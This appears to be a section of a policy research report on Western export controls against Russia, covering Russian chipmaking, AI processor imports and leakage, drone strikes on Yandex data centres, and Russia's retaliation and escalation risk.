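That August, Element borrowed 8.6 billion roubles from a Sberbank company while it was losing money and its revenue was falling. CNews' *Главный микроэлектронный холдинг России занял 8,6 млрд у структуры Сбербанка* (2026) cites people who connect the loan to a shortage of money for a new power-electronics plant. Element's revenue should have grown if the controls had given Russian chipmakers the market that Western companies left. Leakage probably helps explain why it didn't, because a Russian manufacturer that can still buy a Texas Instruments chip through Hong Kong has little reason to switch to a Russian one.

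Russia's small market is another obstacle. Mapper processes at most 5,000 wafers a year. Even if each wafer went through ZNTC's machine 20 times, the machine would be in use for about 2,300 hours, or roughly a quarter of the year. Toolmakers improve their products by selling many of them and learning from their customers' problems, and a country with a handful of small factories gives them few chances to do either.

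China is also under export controls but has made much faster progress than Russia. By July 2026 it had begun to produce its own advanced lithography machines, according to a report on Euronext, although analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that making a handful is far from supporting mass production. Chinese toolmakers have a huge home market, and Chinese factories can still buy many of ASML's less advanced machines, so their engineers have modern equipment to learn from.

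So far, the critics' prediction has mostly failed in Russia, which in four years of pressure has produced one outdated lithography machine, a more advanced prototype and some new materials. The prediction would look stronger if factories were using ZNTC's 130-nanometre machines in large numbers by 2030. The controls do not fully explain the industry's weakness, since it was far behind before 2022 and had failed to catch up when it could buy Western equipment. Chinese toolmakers are a bigger threat to the equipment ban than Russian ones. They already sell Russia many of the machines a chip factory needs, and if they begin to supply lithography machines as well, Russia could modernise its plants without building its own.

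## Russia's access to AI processors

No Russian factory can make AI processors, so Russian companies have to import them or rent time on machines abroad. In principle, AI processors are easier to keep out of Russia than the chips in missiles. A missile's guidance unit needs one signal processor, but training a large AI model takes thousands of processors linked by a fast network for weeks. Running a trained model, known as inference, takes far less computing power for each request. AI processors are also harder to hide, because buyers usually import them inside servers that hold eight processors, weigh more than 100 kilograms and cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

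### What Russia had before the invasion

The largest AI machines that Russian companies have disclosed are Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, three supercomputers that Yandex, the country's main search company, started in 2021. CNews gives their speeds as 21.53, 16.02 and 12.81 petaflops on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves large systems of equations. Their combined speed is about 50 petaflops, or 50 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second.

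Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat AI model, had two smaller machines, Christofari and Christofari Neo. They scored about 7 and 12 petaflops in the November 2021 Top500, a world ranking of supercomputers.

Yandex's machines use Nvidia's A100 processor, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. An A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second of the kind that Linpack measures, so 50 petaflops would take at least 2,600 A100s. Supercomputers typically reach 65 to 75 percent of their theoretical maximum on Linpack, which suggests that Yandex had between 3,500 and 4,000 A100s.

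The Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the Top500 before the invasion, according to *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article Meduza republished from the Russian science outlet T-invariant. But Russia was not among the leaders even when its companies could buy AI processors freely. In January 2022 Meta announced a single cluster with more than 6,000 A100s and plans to expand it to 16,000.

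Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so little is known about what they have added since. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the supercomputers Russia uses to train AI models date from before the war, and that sanctions have halted imports of the American chips needed for training. Customs records show that sanctions have not completely halted these imports.

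### Nvidia products in the customs records

On 5 December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion. According to NV (2026), more than 300 companies supplied them, from countries including China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and most made only one shipment. Most of the products were already under US or EU sanctions when they left for Russia. Nvidia does not sell to Russia directly.

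A few shipments passed through the EU. Luminor, a company in Vantaa, Finland, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the head of Luminor, Gabriel Temin, who denies violating sanctions. Another Finnish company, Finnlife, handled the paperwork for Nvidia computer equipment that went from Turkey to Mayak. Its owner says the goods were not under sanctions.

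TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that nearly 80 of the sellers have appeared on US or EU sanctions lists, while more than 220 have not. Sanctioning sellers after their first shipment would have stopped only some of this trade, because most sold to Russia only once.

Yle's €100 million figure is for Nvidia products in general, not only AI processors. Nvidia also makes graphics cards for gamers, network equipment and small computers for robots, so the figure overstates how much Russian buyers spent on data-centre processors in these shipments.

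Yle's total also leaves out a lot. TechSpot reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 servers made by the American company Dell in five months of 2024. According to records, 998 of them contained Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. The servers were worth around $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total for the whole war. Yle probably missed them because the customs forms listed Dell as the manufacturer. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules, although US law would almost certainly have required a licence.

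Customs data can also undercount ordinary processors. Russian customs figures for 2024 showed a 95 percent fall in imports of Intel processors, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than in 2023. An industry executive suggested that the word "processor" was often missing from the declarations. A total based on product descriptions is therefore a minimum, especially for goods that sellers have reason to disguise.

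The Indian servers could also explain part of the surge in India's exports of tier 3.A goods in the summer of 2024. That tier includes processing units for computers, and the exports came to $300 million over five months. If AI servers made up much of the trade, the US Treasury's warning to Indian banks may have restricted Russian AI more than any other measure, but nobody has published the breakdown by product that would confirm this.

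### How much computing power the leakage could buy

The Indian shipment provides a realistic price for converting Yle's total into a number of processors. Its 1,111 servers were valued at $300 million, or about $270,000 each. A server at that price almost certainly contains eight H100s, so the price per processor is about $34,000, including its share of the rest of the server.

Suppose every euro in Yle's total had gone on such servers:

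servers = $108 million ÷ $270,000 = 400

processors = 400 × 8 = 3,200

That is about as many processors as Yandex had before the war, though on paper each H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 at training AI models. The real number must be lower, because some of the money was spent on other products.

By current standards, 3,200 processors is very few. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 400 servers needed to hold 3,200 would use about 4 megawatts. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in the United States, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment.

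| | Processors | Power | Share of Colossus 2's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three supercomputers | 3,500 to 4,000 A100s | 3 MW | 0.3% |
| Yle's total, if all spent on AI servers | 3,200 H100s | 4 MW | 0.4% |
| Servers from India, 2024 | 8,000 H100s | 10 MW | 1.1% |

Comparing power use overstates Russia's relative computing capacity, because newer processors do more work with the same amount of electricity. Even if Russian buyers had paid only $10,000 per processor, Yle's total would have bought 10,800 processors, which would have needed only about 1.5 percent of the power of Colossus 2.

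If all 8,000 H100s in the Indian shipment arrived and worked, they added about six times the training capacity of Yandex's three supercomputers. A single seller could therefore have increased Russia's training capacity considerably within five months. However, Russian buyers may have spread the servers among many companies, and 50 separate clusters of 160 processors can't train as large a model as one cluster of 8,000.

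In July 2023, Urusov forecast in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* that the computing power available to Russian companies and state agencies would keep falling. He found that parts for ordinary computers were still easy to buy but server equipment had become much scarcer, and he doubted that parallel imports could make up the shortfall. The Indian servers suggest that he was wrong about 2024, but his forecast looks more accurate for the two years since.

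### The fall in server imports

The Russian company Kodik estimates that parallel imports of servers with GPUs fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Delivery times rose from two months to six. The 2024 figure is plausible, since the Indian company alone accounts for more than 1,000 servers. If "tens" means at most 90 servers with eight processors each, Russia imported no more than 720 AI processors this way in 2026.

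This is a much steeper fall than anyone has found for ordinary chips. The estimate comes from one company and covers only parallel imports, so it would miss processors that Chinese manufacturers sell directly to Russia. The longer delivery times suggest that sellers were struggling to find servers or to get them into Russia. If Russian companies had lost interest or run out of money instead, the remaining orders should have arrived at least as fast as before.

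Stricter enforcement is one possible reason and worldwide demand is another. Dealers who can sell every H100 they find to a Chinese buyer have little reason to take the extra risk of supplying Russia. RBC-Ukraine describes an investigation by Gamers Nexus, an American YouTube channel and website, into a network of shell companies that sent H100s and newer H200s to Russia through China. Supplies were disrupted in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left his post. Chinese intermediaries ran short and urgently tried to order from an independent American company, which refused because it feared criminal prosecution.

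The investigation describes only one network, but it suggests an important difference between the trade in H100s and the trade in microcontrollers. Hundreds of distributors stock microcontrollers, so a dealer who loses one source can soon find another. Far fewer companies have large numbers of H100s for sale, and each can see that an order for several hundred is unusual.

### Chinese processors

Sberbank has tried to replace Nvidia's processors with Chinese ones. During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, its chief executive, German Gref, said the bank hoped to use Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI model (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model*). He did not name the chips, but the most advanced Chinese chip at the time, Huawei's Ascend 950, was still behind Nvidia's H200.

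Sberbank has to compete for these chips with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, China's largest internet companies, which were also rushing to order the Ascend 950. They buy on a far larger scale, and the Chinese government wants them to succeed. Six months later, a person with knowledge of Gref's discussions told Reuters they had been inconclusive.

Export controls on China probably contribute to this shortage. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale of advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories, which limits how many AI processors those factories can make. Russia depends on China for chips but is supplied after Chinese customers, so it runs short first.

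The US government has also threatened Chinese manufacturers directly. Urusov recalls that in March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, if it supplied Russia. He expected most Chinese companies to obey the sanctions after seeing what US restrictions had done to Huawei. Such a threat is weaker against Huawei, which has already lost most of its access to American technology. If Huawei does not sell to Sberbank, the more likely reason is that it has better customers at home.

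Russian companies may not need Nvidia's processors for some AI work. T1, a Russian IT group, tested more than 20 AI models on different processors and found no complete replacement for Nvidia, according to Компьютерра's *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена* (2026). But for assistants that search documents and company knowledge bases, inference on the alternatives sometimes cost 40 to 50 percent as much as on Nvidia's processors, with answers of similar quality. T1 estimated that switching could cut the total cost of owning the equipment by up to 25 percent.

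If T1 used Russian prices for Nvidia's products, part of this saving reflects grey-market dealers' markup. These results also concern only inference, so they do not show that Sberbank could train its next GigaChat model on Chinese processors. Training would require getting thousands of them to work together reliably and adapting software written for Nvidia's. Russian companies are still clearly interested. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) describes them as suffering from "microchip hunger" and compares Chinese processors as possible substitutes.

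### Renting computers in Kazakhstan

Russian companies could also rent AI processors in other countries without importing them. Putin has signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. He signed it after Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres, so it may have been meant to protect computers as much as to get round the chip shortage.

Kazakhstan is the obvious candidate. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in Moscow on 26 November 2026 that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market and could count on his country's help. According to Tokayev, Yandex is already Kazakhstan's biggest employer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Gref often visited the Kazakh capital and regularly discussed AI with Tokayev.

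Kazakhstan can also buy current American processors. AsiaOne reports that Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced an order in October for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, as part of a planned $2 billion AI centre. At eight processors per server, the full order would be 2,400 B300s, with more than four times the theoretical training capacity of Yandex's three supercomputers.

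No public evidence shows that Freedom Holding plans to rent these processors to Russian companies. Its head, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but gave up his citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said whether it will move services abroad.

Export controls have traditionally restricted where goods go rather than who rents time on them, so renting could be harder to stop than smuggling. But Sberbank has been under full US blocking sanctions since April 2022, and a Kazakh company that served it would risk secondary sanctions and the loss of its future supply of Nvidia processors. A data centre is much easier to threaten than a Hong Kong trader because it has a known address and a continuing need for new hardware.

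The Kazakh government wants to avoid choosing between suppliers. It has joined both Pax Silica, an American-led AI initiative, and WAICO, its Chinese-led rival. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* attributes the decision to the country's need for technology from both powers and its wish for a say in the rules. According to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, the US government has signalled that Kazakhstan may not be able to belong to both. If hosting Russian companies meant giving up American processors, Kazakhstan would probably turn the companies away, at least for the largest projects.

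### The October strikes on data centres

Ukrainian drones attacked three Yandex data centres in October 2026. They struck Sasovo, which housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, on the night of 7 October, Kaluga the next night, and Vladimir, which housed Galushkin, on the night of 10 October. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Sberbank's data centres were also targeted that month, and that the facilities hit made up about 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity. Most services were running again by November, but Yandex had permanently lost about 3 percent of its cloud customers' affected data. Full repairs could take up to six months.

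Accounts differ on what happened to the supercomputers. Four computing specialists told T-invariant that the machines had probably suffered serious damage, even if the flames never reached them. Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air, which carries soot after a fire. Fine soot particles can cause short circuits on a circuit board because carbon conducts electricity, and smoke can corrode the metal contacts. Yandex had begun to add liquid cooling in the summer of 2026, which would have protected the machines better, but the specialists doubted that the work was finished.

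According to Kommersant, Yandex said on 26 October that all three machines were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, where they would soon start work. Yandex knows the condition of its machines, while the specialists were reasoning from the design of the cooling system. But Yandex also has customers and shareholders to reassure, and it gave no date for the restart. Either way, the machines were out of use for weeks. A source told Forbes that the machines work independently, so Yandex can keep them at separate sites, which should make them harder to destroy together.

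Serious damage would have been very hard to repair because of the shortage of processors. The specialists thought that cleaning the electronics could take months and replacing the A100s could take years, and the import figures support them. Yandex's machines contain 440 to 500 servers' worth of processors. If Russia imports at most 90 such servers a year, replacing them one for one would take all its imports for about five years. Yandex would need only a third as many H100s for the same training capacity, but these would still take nearly two years of imports. An American company could order the same number of servers from a normal supplier.

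Scarcity may also explain why Yandex moved the machines. They were five years old, an age at which many technology companies replace their servers, but Yandex had no easy way to buy new ones. The export controls and drone strikes reinforce each other. The controls make each existing processor more valuable to Russia, which makes data centres better targets, and Russia must try to import a replacement for every processor that Ukraine destroys.

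T-invariant warned that the strikes could put Russia behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. That comparison relies on the Top500 ranking, which includes only machines whose owners submit results. The 8,000 H100s from India are not listed under any Russian name disclosed by their sellers or buyers, so the ranking is a poor guide to Russia's total capacity.

### Small AI modules in weapons

Russia has had much less trouble getting AI hardware for drones. Nvidia sells a line of small computers called Jetson, which students and robot builders use to run AI models without an internet connection. HUR lists a Jetson Orin module from an S-71M cruise missile, and investigators dated it to March 2025. A developer kit for the same product was in a V2U drone, and Ukrainian investigators found another Jetson Orin in an MS001 (a version of the Shahed) that was shot down in June 2025, TechSpot reports.

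Such a module can compare camera images with stored pictures of targets, which may let a drone continue its attack after jamming cuts its radio link. A module's presence in a weapon does not prove that it was used this way or that it worked well.

Each weapon needs only one module. At an assumed $500 each, modules for all of the roughly 34,000 Geran-2s that Russia launched in 2025 would have cost $17 million, less than a sixth of Yle's total. The same sum would buy about 500 H100s, too few to train a leading AI model. The software for recognising vehicles is small enough to train on a handful of gaming graphics cards.

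This makes enforcement harder. Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it would cut off any Jetson distributor that violated US export controls, but the distributor may have sold the module to a buyer who said he was building a robot. A government trying to keep AI out of Russian drones would therefore face the same problem as with microcontrollers. The controls can limit the AI models that Russia trains in data centres while having almost no effect on the AI in its weapons.

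### Chips, money, electricity and people

Putin told Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026 that shortages of electricity, power grids and "complex component base" were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race, and that overcoming them would take massive new investment. He did not blame sanctions, and he may have been describing the whole world's difficulties as well as Russia's. Still, he was acknowledging that Russian AI is short of electricity and grid capacity as well as chips. He has also called on Russia to develop "sovereign" AI on its own infrastructure, which fits poorly with a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad.

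Even without export controls, cost would keep Russia from matching the largest AI data centres. At the price of the Indian servers, enough H100s to use the 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would cost about $25 billion, before buildings and power supply. That is more than five years of Russia's imports of all common high priority goods at the rate of early 2025. Export controls may well explain why Russia lacks a data centre a tenth of that size. Its servers would cost about $2.5 billion, which the state or Sberbank might be able to afford.

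A shortage of electricity might delay a particular site, but it is unlikely to be the main limit at the scale on which Russia has been able to buy processors. The 8,000 H100s from India need only 10 megawatts, no more than a medium-sized factory. Electricity would become more important if the controls ended and Russian companies could buy as many processors as they could pay for. A data centre like Colossus 2 needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and connecting it to the Russian grid would be a major project.

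Emigration probably reduces the quality of Russian AI models more than it reduces the number of processors. The Moscow Times describes an exodus of skilled workers since the invasion, on top of a labour shortage caused by demographic decline. People who can train large models are scarce everywhere and can easily find work abroad. More chips would not bring back those who left, although the lack of chips may have given some of them another reason to leave. Sberbank still released new versions of GigaChat and its video model Kandinsky in November 2026, so enough specialists have stayed to continue development. A company can also adapt a foreign model that is free to download, which takes far less computing power and fewer specialists than training one from scratch.

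Kodik's figures show server imports collapsing between 2024 and 2026. The most likely cause is a shortage of supply, due to some combination of export controls and strong demand elsewhere. Much of the emigration came earlier, in 2022, and the power grid did not deteriorate enough in two years to explain such a fall. Tighter budgets could have reduced orders, but they would not have tripled delivery times. The controls also make strong demand elsewhere worse for Russia, since Russian buyers cannot order from Nvidia and wait their turn.

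## How Russia retaliated, and whether chip controls raised the risk of escalation

Russia has answered Western pressure with nuclear warnings, trade restrictions, takeovers of foreign companies and, according to European governments, sabotage. It has not openly attacked any member of the sanctions coalition. The effect of the chip controls on the risk of escalation is hard to isolate, because the coalition introduced them within days of cutting off Russian banks, freezing the central bank's reserves and sending more weapons to Ukraine.

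The table groups Russia's main responses by the provocation that Russian officials or media named.

| Stated provocation | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by NATO leaders, with sanctions mentioned alongside | 27 February 2022 | Alert for nuclear forces |
| Frozen Russian reserves | 31 March 2022 | Order that "unfriendly" countries pay for gas in roubles |
| The EU's fifth sanctions package | 2 June 2022 | Licences for exports of neon and other noble gases |
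| Seizures of Russian property abroad | April 2023 | State control of the energy companies Fortum and Uniper in Russia |
| New military threats and Western escalation over Ukraine | 19 November 2024 | Revised nuclear doctrine |
| American and British missiles fired into Russia | 21 November 2024 | First strike with the Oreshnik missile |
| Europe's part in the war and, according to one official, its sanctions | September and October 2026 | State control of Nestlé, Auchan, Metro and others in Russia |
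| A possible NATO attack on Kaliningrad | 1 October 2026 | Threat to use every available weapon |
| None, because Russia denies involvement | Throughout the war | Sabotage and cyber operations in Europe |

### The nuclear alert of February 2022

On 27 February 2022 Putin ordered a special alert for Russia's deterrence forces, which include its nuclear weapons. In the Reuters translation carried by Malay Mail (2022), he complained of "unfriendly measures against our country in the economic dimension" and of aggressive statements by leading NATO officials. *Putin orders "special service regime" in Russia's deterrence force*, a report of the same remarks by the Russian state news agency TASS, has him giving the order because of the NATO statements and mentioning the sanctions afterwards.

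The US chip controls were three days old when Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022) notes that Western leaders had just agreed to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, the international payment-messaging system, and to freeze Putin's personal assets. If sanctions contributed to the order, these measures are likelier causes than the chip controls, whose effects Russia could not yet have felt.

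Six days later Putin gave a narrower explanation. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting with female aircrew members of Russian airlines* (2022), he blamed the alert on a suggestion by Liz Truss, then the British foreign secretary, that NATO could get involved in the conflict. He did not give sanctions as a reason, although he had just been talking about them. He said they were "like a war", but "it has not got to that yet".

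News agencies usually quote a stronger version of this remark. Interfax's *Sanctions imposed on Russia are like declaration of war* (2022) has "like the declaration of war", and BBC's *Putin says sanctions over Ukraine are like a declaration of war* has "akin to a declaration of war". The difference probably comes from translation, and all three versions include the qualification. Sanctions angered Putin, but the threshold he set for war was military action. He said without qualification that Russia would treat any country that tried to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine as a participant in the fighting "that very second".

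The alert was also fairly limited. According to Interfax's *Strategic Missile Forces, Northern, Pacific fleets, long-range aviation put on high alert* (2022), the defence ministry said duty shifts at the command posts of these forces had moved to enhanced combat duty. Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine Conflict Update 12* (2022) says this was probably the second of four alert levels, the highest used in peacetime. Missile units in Siberia practised hiding their launchers in the forest. Vasily Lata, a consultant to the Russian think tank PIR Center, read the order as another signal to the West not to interfere in Ukraine.

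### Limits on noble gases

The lasers that print circuit patterns on wafers use a gas mixture that consists mostly of neon. According to Global Trade Alert's *Russian Federation*, companies needed a Russian government licence to export neon and other noble gases from 2 June to 31 December 2022. The Russian broadcaster RT, as cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the rule as a response to the EU's fifth round of sanctions, which had added advanced semiconductors to the banned goods that April. The Russian newspaper Izvestia cited government sources who said Moscow wanted to remind "unfriendly" countries that their chipmakers depended on Russian exports.

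Russia retaliated by restricting exports of gases used to make chips, with little visible effect. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, by DeCarlo and Goodman, reports that neon was already scarce because plants in Ukraine that purified it had stopped by March 2022. Chipmakers had also faced a price shock after Russia seized Crimea. According to the same paper, Ukraine's average export price for these gases rose from $51 per cubic metre in 2014 to $174 in 2015. That increase gave buyers a good reason to look for other suppliers.

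Russia's position in the noble-gas market was weaker than it appeared. Interfax's *Russia launches new neon production* puts Russia's share of world supply at about 30 percent, but The Asia Business Daily puts the Russian share of South Korea's neon imports at only about 5 percent. Both figures can be right if Russian steelworks mostly sold crude gas that other countries purified and re-exported. South Korean chipmakers would then have bought Russian neon as a Ukrainian product. The war had already stopped that trade when the Russian government restricted it.

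TheElec, a South Korean trade publication, reports that the price of neon for the country's chipmakers peaked at 30 million won per 47 litres and later fell to 5 million. The price had risen twentyfold at one point, which implies a pre-war price of around 1.5 million won, so neon still cost about three times as much after the fall as it had before the war. TheElec attributes the decline to Chinese and South Korean suppliers and to weak demand for chips. Chip factories kept running, and the Russian measure expired after seven months.

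Moscow may have wanted to win customers as much as to retaliate. Denis Manturov, then industry minister, said Russia was ready to discuss supplying foreign partners with purified gases. Selling purified gases would have given Russian companies the more profitable part of the business, which Ukraine had previously held.

Russia's later restriction on exports of helium, another gas that chipmakers need, looks similar but was probably not retaliation. Interfax's *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports* (2026) describes export permits under a presidential decree of 8 March 2022 on special trade measures. The government said it wanted to secure supplies for Russian industry, at a time when conflict in the Middle East had cut world helium supply by almost a third. Other such restrictions also seem designed to keep scarce goods in Russia. Interfax (2025) lists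 machine tools, electrical equipment and radar devices among the products whose export Russia limits until the end of 2027, and foreign buyers hardly depend on Russia for machine tools.

### Takeovers of foreign companies

Russia has been taking control of foreign companies since 2023, and did so faster in autumn 2026. On 17 September Putin placed the Russian businesses of Nestlé, the supermarket chain Auchan and two other companies under "temporary management", in which the state appoints someone else to run them. The German retailer Metro's Russian business followed on 28 September. In October he took over the Russian assets of companies including the French flooring maker Tarkett and the Belgian hygiene company Ontex, according to The News International's *Russia targets European firms as Zelenskiy heads to EU summit* (2026).

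Officials gave two reasons for the takeovers, without mentioning export controls in either. Meduza's *Let them be scared* (2026) quotes the Kremlin's description of the companies' home countries as "heavily involved in military operations against our country". A senior government source told Reuters that the takeovers were "asymmetric measures" meant to make Europeans think about the sanctions they were introducing.

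Russia's choice of which foreign companies to seize suggests that chip denial was not its main grievance. If it had been, American businesses should have suffered first, because the United States wrote the foreign direct product rule and is home to most of the companies whose chips turn up in Russian weapons. Yet of 20 foreign-owned companies that Putin placed under temporary management after January 2025, only three had links to the United States, according to a Reuters analysis in The Moscow Times' *As the Kremlin Seizes Control of European Companies* (2026). A person close to Russian financial regulators said that a hard line on American companies was not in Moscow's interest during business talks with Washington. *Moscow's message to European business* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War likewise expects future seizures to depend on Russia's relations with each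 company's home country.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that Russia was punishing whichever government was tightening its export controls. The EU kept adding traders and products to its controls in 2026, while the United States had almost stopped. This explanation cannot be ruled out, but the EU's packages also covered energy, banks and shipping, which earn or cost Russia far more than electronics.

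### Sabotage and cyber operations

Russia has given no motive for sabotage, as its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected accusations of hybrid war in September 2026, but the targets provide some evidence. According to The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026), the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, found that suspected Russian operatives were increasingly attacking railways, energy networks and defence companies. The IISS believed the aim was to weaken European support for Ukraine. Germany and Poland, both important to the flow of weapons into Ukraine, suffered most. Saboteurs retaliating against chip controls would have had more reason to attack chip factories or the agencies that enforce the controls.

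Researchers agree that the attacks are increasing but not on how much. IISS counted 16 percent more sabotage incidents in the year to September 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). The risk consultancy Dragonfly found a 62 percent rise in hybrid attacks, a broader category that includes cyber operations and espionage. Flannery and Lopez Garrido (2026) point out in *Sabotage, drones and airspace violations* that hybrid threats have no agreed definition. The two percentages are therefore not comparable.

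Dragonfly also found that Russian officers were responsible for 64 percent of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). European governments had expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, so Moscow turned to local criminals and people it recruited online. Moscow can disown these recruits more easily but has less control over them. Henry Wilkinson, who co-wrote the Dragonfly report, thinks it is increasingly likely that somebody will be killed, which could force a European government to respond more strongly than either side wants.

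These operations began before the chip controls. One of the most disruptive, the hack of Viasat's satellite internet service, started about an hour before the invasion, when Russian companies could still buy most commercial chips without a licence. The operations may have increased later partly in reaction to sanctions, but weapons deliveries to Ukraine better explain the choice of targets.

### The revised nuclear doctrine

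Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The previous version allowed Russia to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the state's existence was in danger. The new one requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country supported by a nuclear power as a joint attack by both, and it lists a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border as a possible ground for nuclear use.

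These changes closely match Ukraine's situation, and the United States had just allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. The doctrine's conditions for nuclear use are all military. The Kremlin drafted the text after two and a half years of chip controls, and could have added a clause on blockades of vital technology if it had wanted to deter economic pressure.

More recent warnings have also concerned territory and weapons. On 1 October 2026 Putin said Russia would use everything it had, including nuclear weapons, if NATO attacked Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. In the same speech he denied any plan to attack European countries, according to The Straits Times' *World living through a dangerous moment, says Putin* (2026). ABC News' *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (2026) describes the Kaliningrad warning as a restatement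 of existing policy on direct attacks.

In November, former president Dmitry Medvedev wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia "considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike". Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, notes that Medvedev often makes such threats and holds little direct power. The week before, Putin had signed a declaration with Presidents Trump and Xi reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

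### Whether any response was about chips

When Russia responded to a particular measure, it often did so in kind. It answered the freeze on its reserves with a demand about the currency of payment, and it answered seizures of property by seizing property itself. The noble-gas limits fit this pattern as a response to the chip controls, and they are the only response with direct evidence of a connection. The link is still imperfect, because the EU's fifth package also banned Russian coal and closed European ports to Russian ships.

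Russia's differing treatment of coalition members also suggests that it objected more to weapons for Ukraine than to chip controls. South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers, joined the export controls in March 2022 but for years declined to send weapons directly to Ukraine. Putin's sharpest public warning to Seoul, in June 2024, was that supplying lethal weapons would be "a very big mistake". He was trying to prevent arms shipments that had not begun, and he had apparently come to tolerate the export controls South Korea had enforced for two years.

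The sums help explain why the Kremlin complained more about money than about chips. Western governments froze about $300 billion of central bank reserves, about 180 times the roughly $1.65 billion that Russia spent on imported chips and other semiconductor devices in 2020. A missile factory without processors loses far more than the price of the processors. But leaders notice the loss of $300 billion at once, while a chip shortage first appears as late deliveries and excuses from factory managers.

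All this is evidence that Russia did not react strongly to the chip controls in particular, though they may still have added to a general sense of siege. When Putin compared sanctions to war, he was speaking of all of them together, and nobody outside the Kremlin can say how angry he would have been if the coalition had not restricted chips.

### Theories that link denial to war

*Pathways to Russian Escalation Against NATO from the Ukraine War* (2022), by the American research organisation RAND, describes four ways the war might spread. Russia might retaliate belatedly for steps that NATO members had already taken, including sanctions. It might attack because it believed NATO was about to enter the war, or to stop weapons deliveries that were changing the war's course. The fourth route begins with unrest inside Russia that the Kremlin blames on the West. Chip controls could contribute to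 the retaliation and, if they did enough economic damage, to the unrest, but they matter little to the other two routes.

*The Economic Weapon* (2022), by the historian Nicholas Mulder, makes a more general case that economic denial can cause war. Mulder traces modern sanctions to the Allied blockade of the First World War. The League of Nations hoped that fear of another blockade would keep countries at peace, and the threat worked against some small states in the 1920s. But the League's sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935 failed to stop the invasion. They also gave Germany, Italy and Japan another reason to make themselves less vulnerable to blockade, which those countries did partly by conquering land that had the resources they lacked. Their governments may have wanted conquest anyway, but Mulder argues that sanctions made it seem more urgent.

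The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the trade a country expects in future affects its choice between peace and war more than the trade it has now. In his theory, a country that depends on imports has good reason to stay at peace if it expects to keep getting them. If it expects to lose them, it also expects to grow weaker, and may prefer to fight while it still can.

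Suppose a country's strength is 100 with normal trade and would fall to 60 after a complete cut-off, while a war would leave it at 70 on average, after losses. If the country expects trade to continue, waiting is worth 100 and is better than war. If it thinks a cut-off is 90 percent likely, waiting is worth only 64 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100), and war looks better. But if smugglers supply enough to keep the country at 90 even after a cut-off, waiting is worth 91 at the same likelihood, and war looks worse again.

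Japan in 1941 is the standard example of an embargo leading to war. The United States froze Japanese assets in July, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina. Officials then refused to release the frozen dollars for oil purchases, so the freeze became an oil embargo. Historians still argue about whether President Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Japan had bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders concluded that they must either abandon their war in China or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. In December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering.

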